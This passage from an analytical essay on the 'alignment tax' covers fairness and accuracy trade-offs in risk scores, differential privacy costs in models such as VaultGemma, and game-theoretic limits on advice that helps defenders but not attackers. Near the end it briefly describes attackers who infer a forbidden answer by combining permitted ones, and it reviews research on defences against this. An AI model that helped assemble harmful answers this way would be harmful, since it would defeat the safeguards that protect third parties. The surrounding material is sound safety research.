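People who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating if they belong to the first group. The tool could instead have false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both groups. But then a high-risk rating would be right 70% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. The base rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Any tool with equal predictive values in that county must have unequal error rates, unless it makes no false alarms.

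Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three requirements for scores that are probabilities. The first is calibration within each group, so that, for example, 40% of the people in each group with a score of 40% reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

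A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else, with the same values in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

If x is zero, y must be one, and the predictions are perfect. Otherwise p/(1 − p) equals x/(1 − y), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The theorem applies to every method of assigning scores, including a human expert's judgement.

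With equal base rates, giving everybody the same score meets all three requirements, though such a score is useless. The exception for perfect predictions matters more to the alignment tax, because it means that the most accurate system possible also meets every requirement. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, extended this to imperfect systems. They proved that if scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, then

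total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group share

Total unfairness is a weighted sum of the violations of the three requirements. The difference in group share is a group's share of all reoffenders minus its share of everyone else. In the example with 2,000 people, the first group makes up 62.5% of the reoffenders and 41.7% of the others, a difference of 20.8 points. Halving the squared error would halve the total unfairness. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only replace one kind of unfairness with another, and Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness methods mostly do this on standard datasets. But violations in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a low total doesn't guarantee a system is fair by each measure.

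The conflict is also milder if small differences between groups are acceptable. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how many combinations of error rates become possible when each measure can differ by a few points. With base rates of 50% and 30% again, and differences of up to five points allowed, a tool could have predictive values of 80% and 75%, false negative rates of 50% and 45%, and false positive rates of 12.5% and 7.9%. It would miss about half of reoffenders, but its high-risk ratings would be more reliable than those in the table.

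Bell and colleagues' formula also implies that, with these base rates and this tolerance, three-quarters of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates are acceptable. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula uses accuracy instead of predictive value, and equal accuracy can hold alongside equal error rates. A tool that is wrong about 30% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else is 70% accurate in any group.

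They then looked for fair selections of people in five real datasets, using predictive value. They found a fair selection of every size they tried for predicting employment, where base rates were between 42% and 50% across four racial groups. They found none for results in a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns. Their search program was given everyone's outcome, so the results show that fair selections often exist, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find them.

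### A fairness rule that costs accuracy

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a system to give positive answers at the same rate in each group. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that under exact parity, the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the sum is at least 20 percentage points.

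A perfect system would answer yes for 50% of one group and 30% of the other, but parity requires the same rate for both. If the rate is 40%, at least 10% of each group must get a wrong answer. If it is 50%, at least 20% of the second group must. Whatever the rate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. Even a system that predicted every outcome correctly would have to give some people an answer that contradicted its prediction, so greater capability can't remove the loss.

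The effect on overall accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. If the second group is a tenth of the population, saying yes to 50% of each group can keep the overall error rate down to 2%, but all the errors fall on the smaller group. Relaxing the rule so that the rates of positive answers can differ by five points lowers the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates from 20 points to 15. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the frontier between fairness and the predictive information in a model's features, and the gap in base rates determines the frontier's slope.

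Zhao and Gordon's bound sets a minimum error rate, but it doesn't predict how much worse an imperfect system will become. They tested it on US census records from 1994, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7 points. An ordinary neural network's error rates already added up to 27.5 points, so the theorem doesn't imply that parity would make it less accurate.

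They then trained the network against an adversary, a second network trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features. A stronger penalty put more pressure on the first network to make that information harder to recover.

| Strength of the penalty | Gap in positive answers (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5 | 15.7% |
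| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 20.1% |

Closing most of the gap lowered the network's accuracy by 0.9 points. Closing another 0.4 points of the gap lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 points. The theorem doesn't explain the second loss, because the sum of the errors was already far above the minimum. The training method is a more likely cause.

### Conflicts of values and losses of capability

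Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish an alignment tax, because a tool whose designers ignored fairness would also violate at least one of the three requirements. A developer can keep the most accurate calibrated scores available and accept that the groups' average scores will differ, which trades one standard of fairness for another without reducing accuracy. By contrast, if perfect prediction is possible and base rates differ, the best system that satisfies exact demographic parity makes more mistakes than the best system without that requirement.

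Even then, the system may not have lost any ability. Developers can often achieve parity by leaving a model's scores alone and setting a different cut-off for each group. The model still predicts as well as before, but the decisions rely less on its predictions. Zhao and Gordon's adversary pushes the network to discard information from its features. Both methods can make decisions less accurate, but only the first leaves an accurate model for other uses.

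A theorem about chatbots would need the same care, because a drop in measured helpfulness may consist entirely of refusals that the developer wanted in order to make the model harmless. The drop would be evidence of lost capability only if it appeared on tasks that the safety requirement permits.

### What fairness costs in practice

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much fairness rules would reduce public safety in pretrial detention. They trained their own risk model on 3,377 defendants from Broward County and assumed that judges would detain 30% of them. The safest policy, detaining everyone above a single risk threshold, would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

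| Requirement | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the safest policy would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

These losses come from changing the thresholds while the risk model stays the same. They also partly reflect a conflict of values, because a single threshold treats people with equal risk equally, which is another standard of fairness. Equal base rates wouldn't necessarily remove the losses. Two groups can have the same average risk while one has more members at the top of the scale, and a single threshold would then detain more people from that group.

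Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making models fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where an organisation must choose whom to help. In one, Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. Fairness was judged by recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. Without an adjustment, recall in the Kansas programme was about 50% higher for white people, and the disparity was as large as 250% in a programme for students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador.

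Rodolfa and colleagues changed how many people each programme would take from each group, without changing the total. This greatly reduced the disparities in tests on later data. The share of places that went to people in need changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

They attribute this to how few people these programmes can help. Those just below the cut-off are then almost as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping some of them makes little difference. They expect larger losses if a programme has more places or if a model predicts much less well for one group. They also equalised only recall, so their result doesn't contradict the larger losses that Corbett-Davies and colleagues found for other rules when judges detain 30% of people.

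More recent experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on how hard developers push for fairness. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports that accuracy on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, stayed fairly stable or rose slightly under mild pressure towards fairness and fell visibly under strong pressure.

An adjustment meant to increase fairness can also fail to do so. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested group-specific thresholds in areas such as lending, healthcare and education. The thresholds reduced unfairness in nine of the 14 cases where the gap in positive answers between groups was above 20 points before the adjustment. They increased unfairness in three of the four cases where the gap was below five points. Small groups and thresholds fitted to the training data accounted for the five failures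 among the larger gaps, so better measurement might prevent some of them.

### When fairness and accuracy improve together

All these accuracy estimates depend on the records used to check the predictions. Records of reoffending show only whom the police arrested again. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, a model can appear accurate because it repeats the bias in those arrests.

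Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness rule can raise true accuracy when the training data are biased. Suppose an employer has 270 strong applicants from a minority group, of whom 180 would do well in the job and 90 would not. The best policy is to hire all of them. If two-thirds of the successes are missing from the training data, leaving 60 successes and 90 failures, a program that minimises errors on those data will reject all 270.

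A rule called equal opportunity, which requires the program to accept the same share of the applicants who would succeed from each group, can prevent this. To reject everyone in the minority group, the program would also have to reject everyone in the majority group, where the records are accurate and the mistakes would add many recorded errors. If the minority group is a third of all applicants, the program makes the fewest recorded errors by adopting the policy that is truly best. Equal opportunity also works if the records wrongly list some successes as failures, as long as the data are not too noisy.

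The proof assumes unlimited data and groups with equal true base rates, which avoids the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any family of classifiers, provided the most accurate classifier is already fair. The result also depends on the fairness rule. Demographic parity fails in Blum and Stangl's example of missing successes because the truly best policy accepts a smaller share of the minority applicants who remain in the records than of majority applicants.

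The constrained-optimum lemma still holds, because the employer would not have found the best policy without the rule. The same is true of the developer who follows a flawed training score.

Better data can also improve fairness without any rule. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property taxes using 26 million home sales from 95% of US counties. Local officials tax each home based on their estimate of its value. They often have little information, so their estimates cluster around the average, and owners of cheap homes pay too much. Smith and colleagues measured fairness by how nearly proportional taxes would be to sale prices.

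They built two simple models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each home and the other using every fact available. In 908 counties the extra facts significantly changed both accuracy and fairness, and in 907 of those both improved. In a second test, they added census data about neighbourhoods to the officials' own estimates. Accuracy and fairness both improved in 229 of the 238 counties with significant changes.

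These counties therefore seem well inside the frontier. Smith and colleagues expect that tradeoffs could be more common where officials already use good models and data. Even now, greater accuracy doesn't always make the property tax fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appeal their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal can correct a mistake and still shift more of the tax onto people with cheaper homes.

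## Does the loss shrink with more data? Privacy and accuracy

Better data can make a system both fairer and more accurate, and more data also helps a model that must protect people's privacy. The main theorem on privacy and accuracy sets a minimum error for every private method, but that minimum falls as the number of records grows. The loss is harder to reduce for knowledge that appears in only one or two records.

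### Differential privacy

Even a simple statistic such as a median can expose someone's data, as Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) point out in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. The median of 101 salaries is one person's exact salary, so publishing it reveals that person's record.

Differential privacy prevents this by requiring some randomness. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

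Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a dataset contains your record rather than a stranger's. If δ is negligible, seeing the output can raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1, 88% when ε is 2 and 99.97% when ε is 8.

Delta (δ) allows a small probability that this limit fails. It should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that published one random record in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. Bassily and colleagues consider the guarantee meaningful if ε is below 1 and δ is far below 1/n.

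Developers usually train private models with DP-SGD, a noisy version of ordinary training. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate a separate gradient (direction of improvement) for each example.
3. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no example has too much influence.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the size of the batch.
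5. Move the parameters a little in the resulting direction.

The developer then calculates ε and δ for the whole run from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch.

### A minimum error that falls with data

Bassily and colleagues proved a lower bound for a very simple task, publishing an average. Each of n people has a list of d numbers, which we can treat as a vector of length one. For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, there is some dataset on which the published average has a substantial chance of being wrong by at least a constant times

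√d / (εn)

The bound levels off at a constant, because an algorithm that ignores the data and always publishes zero is wrong by at most one.

The idea behind the bound is that a sufficiently accurate average lets an observer tell whose data went into it. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10,000 numbers, each randomly 0.01 or −0.01. To test whether you are one of them, an observer multiplies each of your numbers by the corresponding number in the average and adds up the results. If your record is in the data, it contributes 1/n, or 0.001, to this score. A stranger's score averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the observer can classify people correctly about 94% of the time.

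To hide you, the algorithm has to add noise of about 1/n, or 0.001, to the score. A random error of length α changes the score by about α/√d, so α has to be about √d/n, or 0.1. With many more people, the variation in their data would also add noise to your score. But differential privacy must protect you even from an observer who knows everybody else's records and can subtract them, so the algorithm still has to add noise of its own.

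An average from a random sample has some error even without privacy, up to about 1/√n here. The table compares this error with the error due to privacy for d = 10,000 and ε = 1, leaving out the theorem's unspecified constant.

| People | Error from privacy | Error from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

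With a thousand people, privacy adds about three times as much error as sampling does, but with a million it adds only a tenth as much as sampling. The two errors are equal when the number of people, n, is d/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of people needed to make them equal.

The same formula limits how well a private algorithm can train a model. Bassily and colleagues proved this for convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. They also proved that noisy gradient training comes within logarithmic factors of the limit, so no private method could do much better on the hardest of these problems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' privacy argument about large models relies on bounds of this kind, with d as the number of parameters. But if developers increase parameters and data at the same rate, √d/n still falls.

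Theory is less complete for neural networks, whose training losses are not convex. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) analyses a small image network and finds that private training needs useful patterns to stand out more clearly from noise in the data than ordinary training does.

### Why rare cases are different

A low average error can hide a large loss on unusual examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a dataset as a mixture of a few common types and many rare ones, where a type might be a particular species of bird photographed from a particular angle. If the training data contain only one example of a type, there is no way to tell whether that type will come up again. Ignoring all such examples would mean missing the types that do, so the most accurate learner has to memorise every one of these examples. By Feldman's definition,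 a model has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example but probably wouldn't have otherwise.

Suppose there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 types, and the types' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. With ten possible labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that guesses the labels of those single examples has an error about seven percentage points higher.

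Differential privacy directly limits memorisation. If a private learner would label an example correctly with probability q without having seen it, seeing it can raise that probability to at most e^ε × q + δ. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 1, the maximum is about 27%. In the example with 50,000 types, this limit alone adds almost six percentage points of error.

More data reduces the loss only if it doesn't add new types at the same rate. Feldman calculated the effect for ten labels and a limit on memorisation equivalent to ε = 1.8.

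| Types | Examples | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 |

With five times as many examples of the same types, the added error fell by more than half. When the number of types also increased fivefold, the added error hardly changed.

The theorem assumes that a learner can't work out a rare type's label from the other types. If it can, it doesn't need to memorise, and the loss disappears. Evidence from real images suggests this assumption often holds. Feldman reports that most examples that private models get wrong are outliers or atypical, and that removing memorised examples from the training data significantly reduces an ordinary model's accuracy.

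The first two rows of the table could also describe two groups in one dataset, a minority with 10,000 examples and a majority with 50,000. The minority would then lose more than twice as much accuracy under the same privacy rule. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this pattern in networks trained with DP-SGD. One network, which classified faces by gender, was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than without privacy. Feldman suggests that developers could balance the losses by giving groups different levels of privacy. The smaller group would then have weaker protection, though its members may already be easier to single out.

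### Learning from public data first

Tramèr and Boneh (2020) name two remedies in the title *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*. Features are the patterns a model uses to interpret its input. A developer can get good features by first training the model on public data without noise, then using DP-SGD only for the sensitive data. The model then has less to learn from the sensitive data, and it may be able to predict a rare record from public knowledge without memorising it.

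De and colleagues (2022) used this method with larger models and more computing power in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reaching 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet with an ε of only 0.5. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 91.0%. Li and colleagues (2021) made a similar case for text in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*.

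The choice of public data matters too. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose the mixture of public datasets that best suits the private data, without leaking the private data. The experimenters pretrained a small language model on a mixture of up to 16 public sources, then trained it privately on emails from the energy company Enron. With ε = 1, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was about 13% lower with the chosen mixture than with equal shares of every source.

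However, the guarantee covers only the second stage. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, question whether developers should treat data scraped from the web as public. They warn that calling models pretrained on such data "private" could cause harm and erode trust in differential privacy. They also doubt that standard tests show how well the method would work on sensitive data, which may look very different from anything on the web. This is a reason for caution about the ImageNet result, since similar photographs are common online. Finally, the method works best with the largest models, which people can't run on their own devices, so they may have to send their private data to a company to use one.

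### VaultGemma

A developer can avoid the dispute about public data by using DP-SGD from the start. Google did this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it released in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma team, 2025) describes training on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

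Such training needs very large batches, because a larger batch dilutes the noise. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Based on the published settings, the total length of the noise in each step was about 4% of the maximum allowed for a single gradient. With a batch of 5,000, the same noise would have been almost four times that maximum and would have overwhelmed the gradient.

Google chose these settings with the help of *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, a study by McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025). In the announcement *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the study's main practical lesson is to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without privacy. They also report that relaxing ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer adds data or computing power.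 Part of the tax is therefore computing power that the developer could otherwise have used to train a larger model.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google calls its non-private counterpart, and with OpenAI's GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
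| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The largest loss is on trivia, as one would expect if private training mainly prevents a model from learning rare facts. Gemma 3 also had a newer training method, so the comparison is imperfect.

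In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of these continuations. If a fact appears in only one sequence, Sinha and McKenna write, the model "essentially does not know that fact". Feldman's limit explains this, because if a question has 1,000 equally plausible answers, a model with ε = 2 that has seen the right one in only one sequence can give it with a probability of at most 0.7%.

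The protection for a whole document or person is weaker. The same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately, so ε for all seven together could be as high as 14. VaultGemma's δ is also slightly above one divided by the number of sequences, whereas Bassily and colleagues would want it far below that.

### Private models and false statements

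Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that when private models haven't learned a fact, they tend to make something up instead of saying that they don't know. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. They ran the same test on VaultGemma and Gemma 3 without further training.

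| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma | 43.2% | 39.5% |

Private fine-tuning did little harm to what GPT-J already knew, but even a weak privacy guarantee removed most of what fine-tuning had taught it about AI. The difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant for the AI articles, though VaultGemma's deficits were statistically significant. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's probabilities over more possible next words, which may make false ones more likely. Improving privacy can therefore worsen truthfulness, which is also a safety property.

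They also taught invented facts to GPT-2 and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it, and with ε of 13 or less the model learned nothing. Ramesh and colleagues take this as a sign that models will rarely learn facts under meaningful privacy guarantees. But their dataset had only 30 facts and, counting repeats, 580 sentences. Noise does the most damage when data are scarce, and VaultGemma learned at least some facts with an ε of 2. An ε of 13 also barely limits what a model can learn from one sentence, so the definition of privacy doesn't explain the failure.

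Another 2026 paper, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, objects that DP-SGD protects against an attacker who has the model's parameters, while users of most commercial models see only its answers. Developers may therefore be using stronger protection than they need. This objection doesn't apply to VaultGemma, whose parameters anyone can download. Protecting only the answers also wouldn't remove the accuracy loss on rare cases if developers still required differential privacy, because Feldman's theorem holds even for a system that answers a single question and protects only the labels in its training data.

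### How much of the loss is unavoidable

These results come closer to proving an alignment tax than the theorems about image restoration or fairness. They cover every method that meets the definition, and they show a tradeoff between a safety property (privacy) and a capability (knowledge of rare facts).

Even so, these results don't show that a private model must be five years behind. With a billion parameters, 13 billion sequences and an ε of 2, Bassily and colleagues' formula gives a gap of about one part in a million. The formula assumes a convex problem, which training a language model is not, so it can't predict VaultGemma's gap, but it gives no reason to think the gap is permanent. Feldman's limit also loosens quickly with repetition. For a question with 1,000 plausible answers, it disappears once the right one has appeared in four sequences. Better training methods and more computing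 power could therefore recover much of the accuracy VaultGemma lost.

More data can't recover information that appears in only one sequence, and the privacy guarantee is meant to stop a model from learning it. But DP-SGD treats a patient's diagnosis and an obscure public fact the same way. A developer could train without noise on text that is certainly public, such as an encyclopaedia, and add noise only when training on everything else. The size of the tax would then depend partly on how much text the developer could safely treat as public.

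## Can an AI help the honest user without helping the attacker?

VaultGemma's training couldn't distinguish a private fact from an obscure public one, so it had to treat them alike. Chatbots have a similar problem with people because an honest user and an attacker can ask the same question. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a sufficiently capable AI could avoid this problem by finding advice that helps only the honest user.

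Mattsson and colleagues open with an example about bullying. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch for, it listed tactics that a bully could also use. When asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person, it said this was impossible but it could get close. Its new advice, such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager, seems more useful to a victim than to a bully. But a real victim might have learned more from the list of tactics. One example can't show whether a better answer exists, so the researchers turned to game theory.

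### A game with public advice

In their main model, a defender and an attacker each choose an action once, at the same time. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Each can choose at random, with any odds, so that the opponent can't predict the choice. The defender's best strategy guarantees the highest possible minimum for the defender's average payoff, whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best strategy holds that payoff to the lowest possible maximum, whatever the defender does. In every such game this minimum and maximum are equal, and game theorists call this number the value of the game.

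Both players know all the payoffs but have limited computing power. They can solve systems of linear equations, but may be unable to find their best strategies in a large game. The AI has no such limit, and both players can read its advice. Mattsson and colleagues proved that the following can't all be true if the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender:

- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice allows the defender to work out the defender's best strategy.
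- **Less than maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker still can't work out the attacker's best strategy.
- **No knowledge of who is asking:** the advice, and everything needed to understand it, is equally available to both players.

If the defender can work out their best strategy from the advice, the attacker can work out the defender's strategy too, and the proof shows that the attacker can then use it to compute their own. The hard part of a large game is finding which actions are worth using. The defender's best strategy shows which actions the defender will use, and the attacker's useful actions are those that do best against it. The attacker then only has to solve a system of linear equations to find the probabilities that make all the defender's chosen actions equally good. This works in almost every zero-sum game, except those with certain exact coincidences in their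 payoffs.

One of their examples involves two targets, left and right. The defender has guards of different strengths and divides them between the targets. The attacker has half the guards' total strength and uses all of it on one target, where the stronger side wins. The defender wins ties on the right, and a coin toss decides ties on the left.

Suppose the guards' strengths are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The defender can split them evenly by putting 5 and 3 at one target and 4, 2 and 2 at the other. The defender's best strategy is to split them evenly two-thirds of the time and put more strength at the left target the rest of the time. The attacker should attack the left target two-thirds of the time. If the strengths are 5, 5 and 4, no even split exists, and the attacker should choose each target half the time.

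The attacker therefore needs to know whether an even split exists. With hundreds of guards, this can be extremely hard to work out, and no known method is always fast. But anyone who sees the defender's best strategy can check whether it includes an even split.

### What the theorem counts as harm

In this theorem, harm means that the attacker can work out a strategy, whether or not the attacker does more damage. With the five guards, a defender who follows the advice wins two-thirds of the time whichever target the attacker chooses, so an attacker who knew nothing and tossed a coin would do just as well as one who had worked out a strategy.

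More generally, a defender who plays the best strategy gets at least the value of the game, whatever the attacker has learned. Public advice can leave this defender worse off than no advice only if the attacker's earlier mistakes had helped the defender more than the defender's own mistakes had hurt. People who never see the advice are in greater danger, because an attacker who plays the best strategy can hold them to the value of the game or less.

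The theorem also rules out only an extreme combination, because an AI fails to be maximally helpful if the defender can't work out the exact best strategy in even one game. An AI that gave defenders 99% of the possible benefit and attackers almost none would be consistent with the theorem, which sets no minimum size for the loss. The result matters only if the attacker couldn't have found the strategy unaided. Ordinary computers can quickly solve zero-sum games of moderate size, so the theorem is of practical interest for games like the one with hundreds of guards, where the number of possible strategies is enormous.

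The AI in this model also loses no capability. It can compute everything and only withholds some of the results, so the tax is a reduction in the help that honest users receive. As in image restoration, more computing power can't remove the conflict, because the AI lacks information, in this case about who is asking.

### Facts that only one side can use

Mattsson and colleagues also studied games in which the players can compute whatever they need but don't know some fact that the AI knows. In one, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, each player gets 1/2.

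Without advice, each player averages 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the attacker still guesses right half the time. The defender gets 1/2 in those cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they both go to the right place and get 1/2 each. Public advice therefore can't help the defender, however the AI words it.

In another game, the AI can help the defender by choosing which facts to publish. The game has four equally likely states, A to D. A defender who knows the state can get the full payoff of 1 in A and B, while an attacker who knows the state can hold the defender's payoff to 0 in C and D. The table shows the defender's average payoff, assuming players who don't know the state choose at random.

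| State | AI reveals nothing | AI reveals every state | AI reveals only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Full disclosure gives the defender no net benefit, because the losses in C and D cancel the gains in A and B. Selective disclosure gives the defender all the benefit that public advice can offer in this game, without helping the attacker. Advising a bullied worker to keep notes is similar, since a bully can do little with that advice. But the AI has to know which facts only defenders can use. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best selection can be computationally very hard, even in a restricted class of security games.

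All these games assume pure conflict, but real opponents often share some interests. For example, both may prefer no attack to a costly failed one. Mattsson and colleagues show that in such cases a well-meaning AI can make the defender worse off just by being there. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2.

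Adding an AI that knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly lowers the defender's average payoff from 2 to −3.5. The AI will always reveal a strong defender, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker will therefore take silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing. Private advice doesn't always avoid the problem. In a similar example, the attacker knows that the AI will inform the defender and changes plans accordingly, which lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

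### Harm pieced together from harmless answers

Publishing only the facts that seem harmless can still help an attacker who combines them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied attackers who never receive a forbidden answer but infer it from several permitted ones. They measure the information that leaks by the attacker's confidence in the dangerous answer:

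leak = confidence afterwards × log(confidence afterwards / confidence before)

A rise in confidence from 10% to 90% counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, though both are ninefold increases.

If a developer limits the expected leak from each answer to ε, the guaranteed limit for k answers is k × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. To guarantee a fixed total, the developer must therefore make ε smaller as the number of questions grows. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to do this by randomly replacing some answers with blanks. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak one unit, and the developer accepts a total of half a unit over ten independent questions. Each answer may then leak 0.05 units on average, so the model can answer only 5% of the time, and honest users would lose 95% of the usefulness.

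One crude defence blanks harmless answers as often as revealing ones. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under any defence that keeps the leak from each answer below ε, an honest user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts from an answer. One amount depends on how much the user's question differs from the attacker's, and the other on how far the answer would steer an attacker towards harmless conclusions. A historian asking about medieval trade may therefore lose nothing, while a toxicologist who needs exactly what a poisoner needs can learn little more than ε. They conclude that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users, but under their theorem most of this loss falls on people whose work resembles the attacker's.

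Training and filters that make bad behaviour less likely without removing it have proven limits too. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) showed this, and later work such as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) confirmed it for filters.

### Giving less than perfect help

Mattsson and colleagues suggest several ways to get around their theorem. One is to accept imperfect advice, for example by letting users calculate only a nearly optimal strategy. This is an alignment tax, and they expect competition to discourage it because companies train their models to satisfy users.

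The tax may be small if developers choose carefully what to leave out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that would be safe for anyone to read, instead of guessing the user's intentions and then complying or refusing. During training, the reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is.

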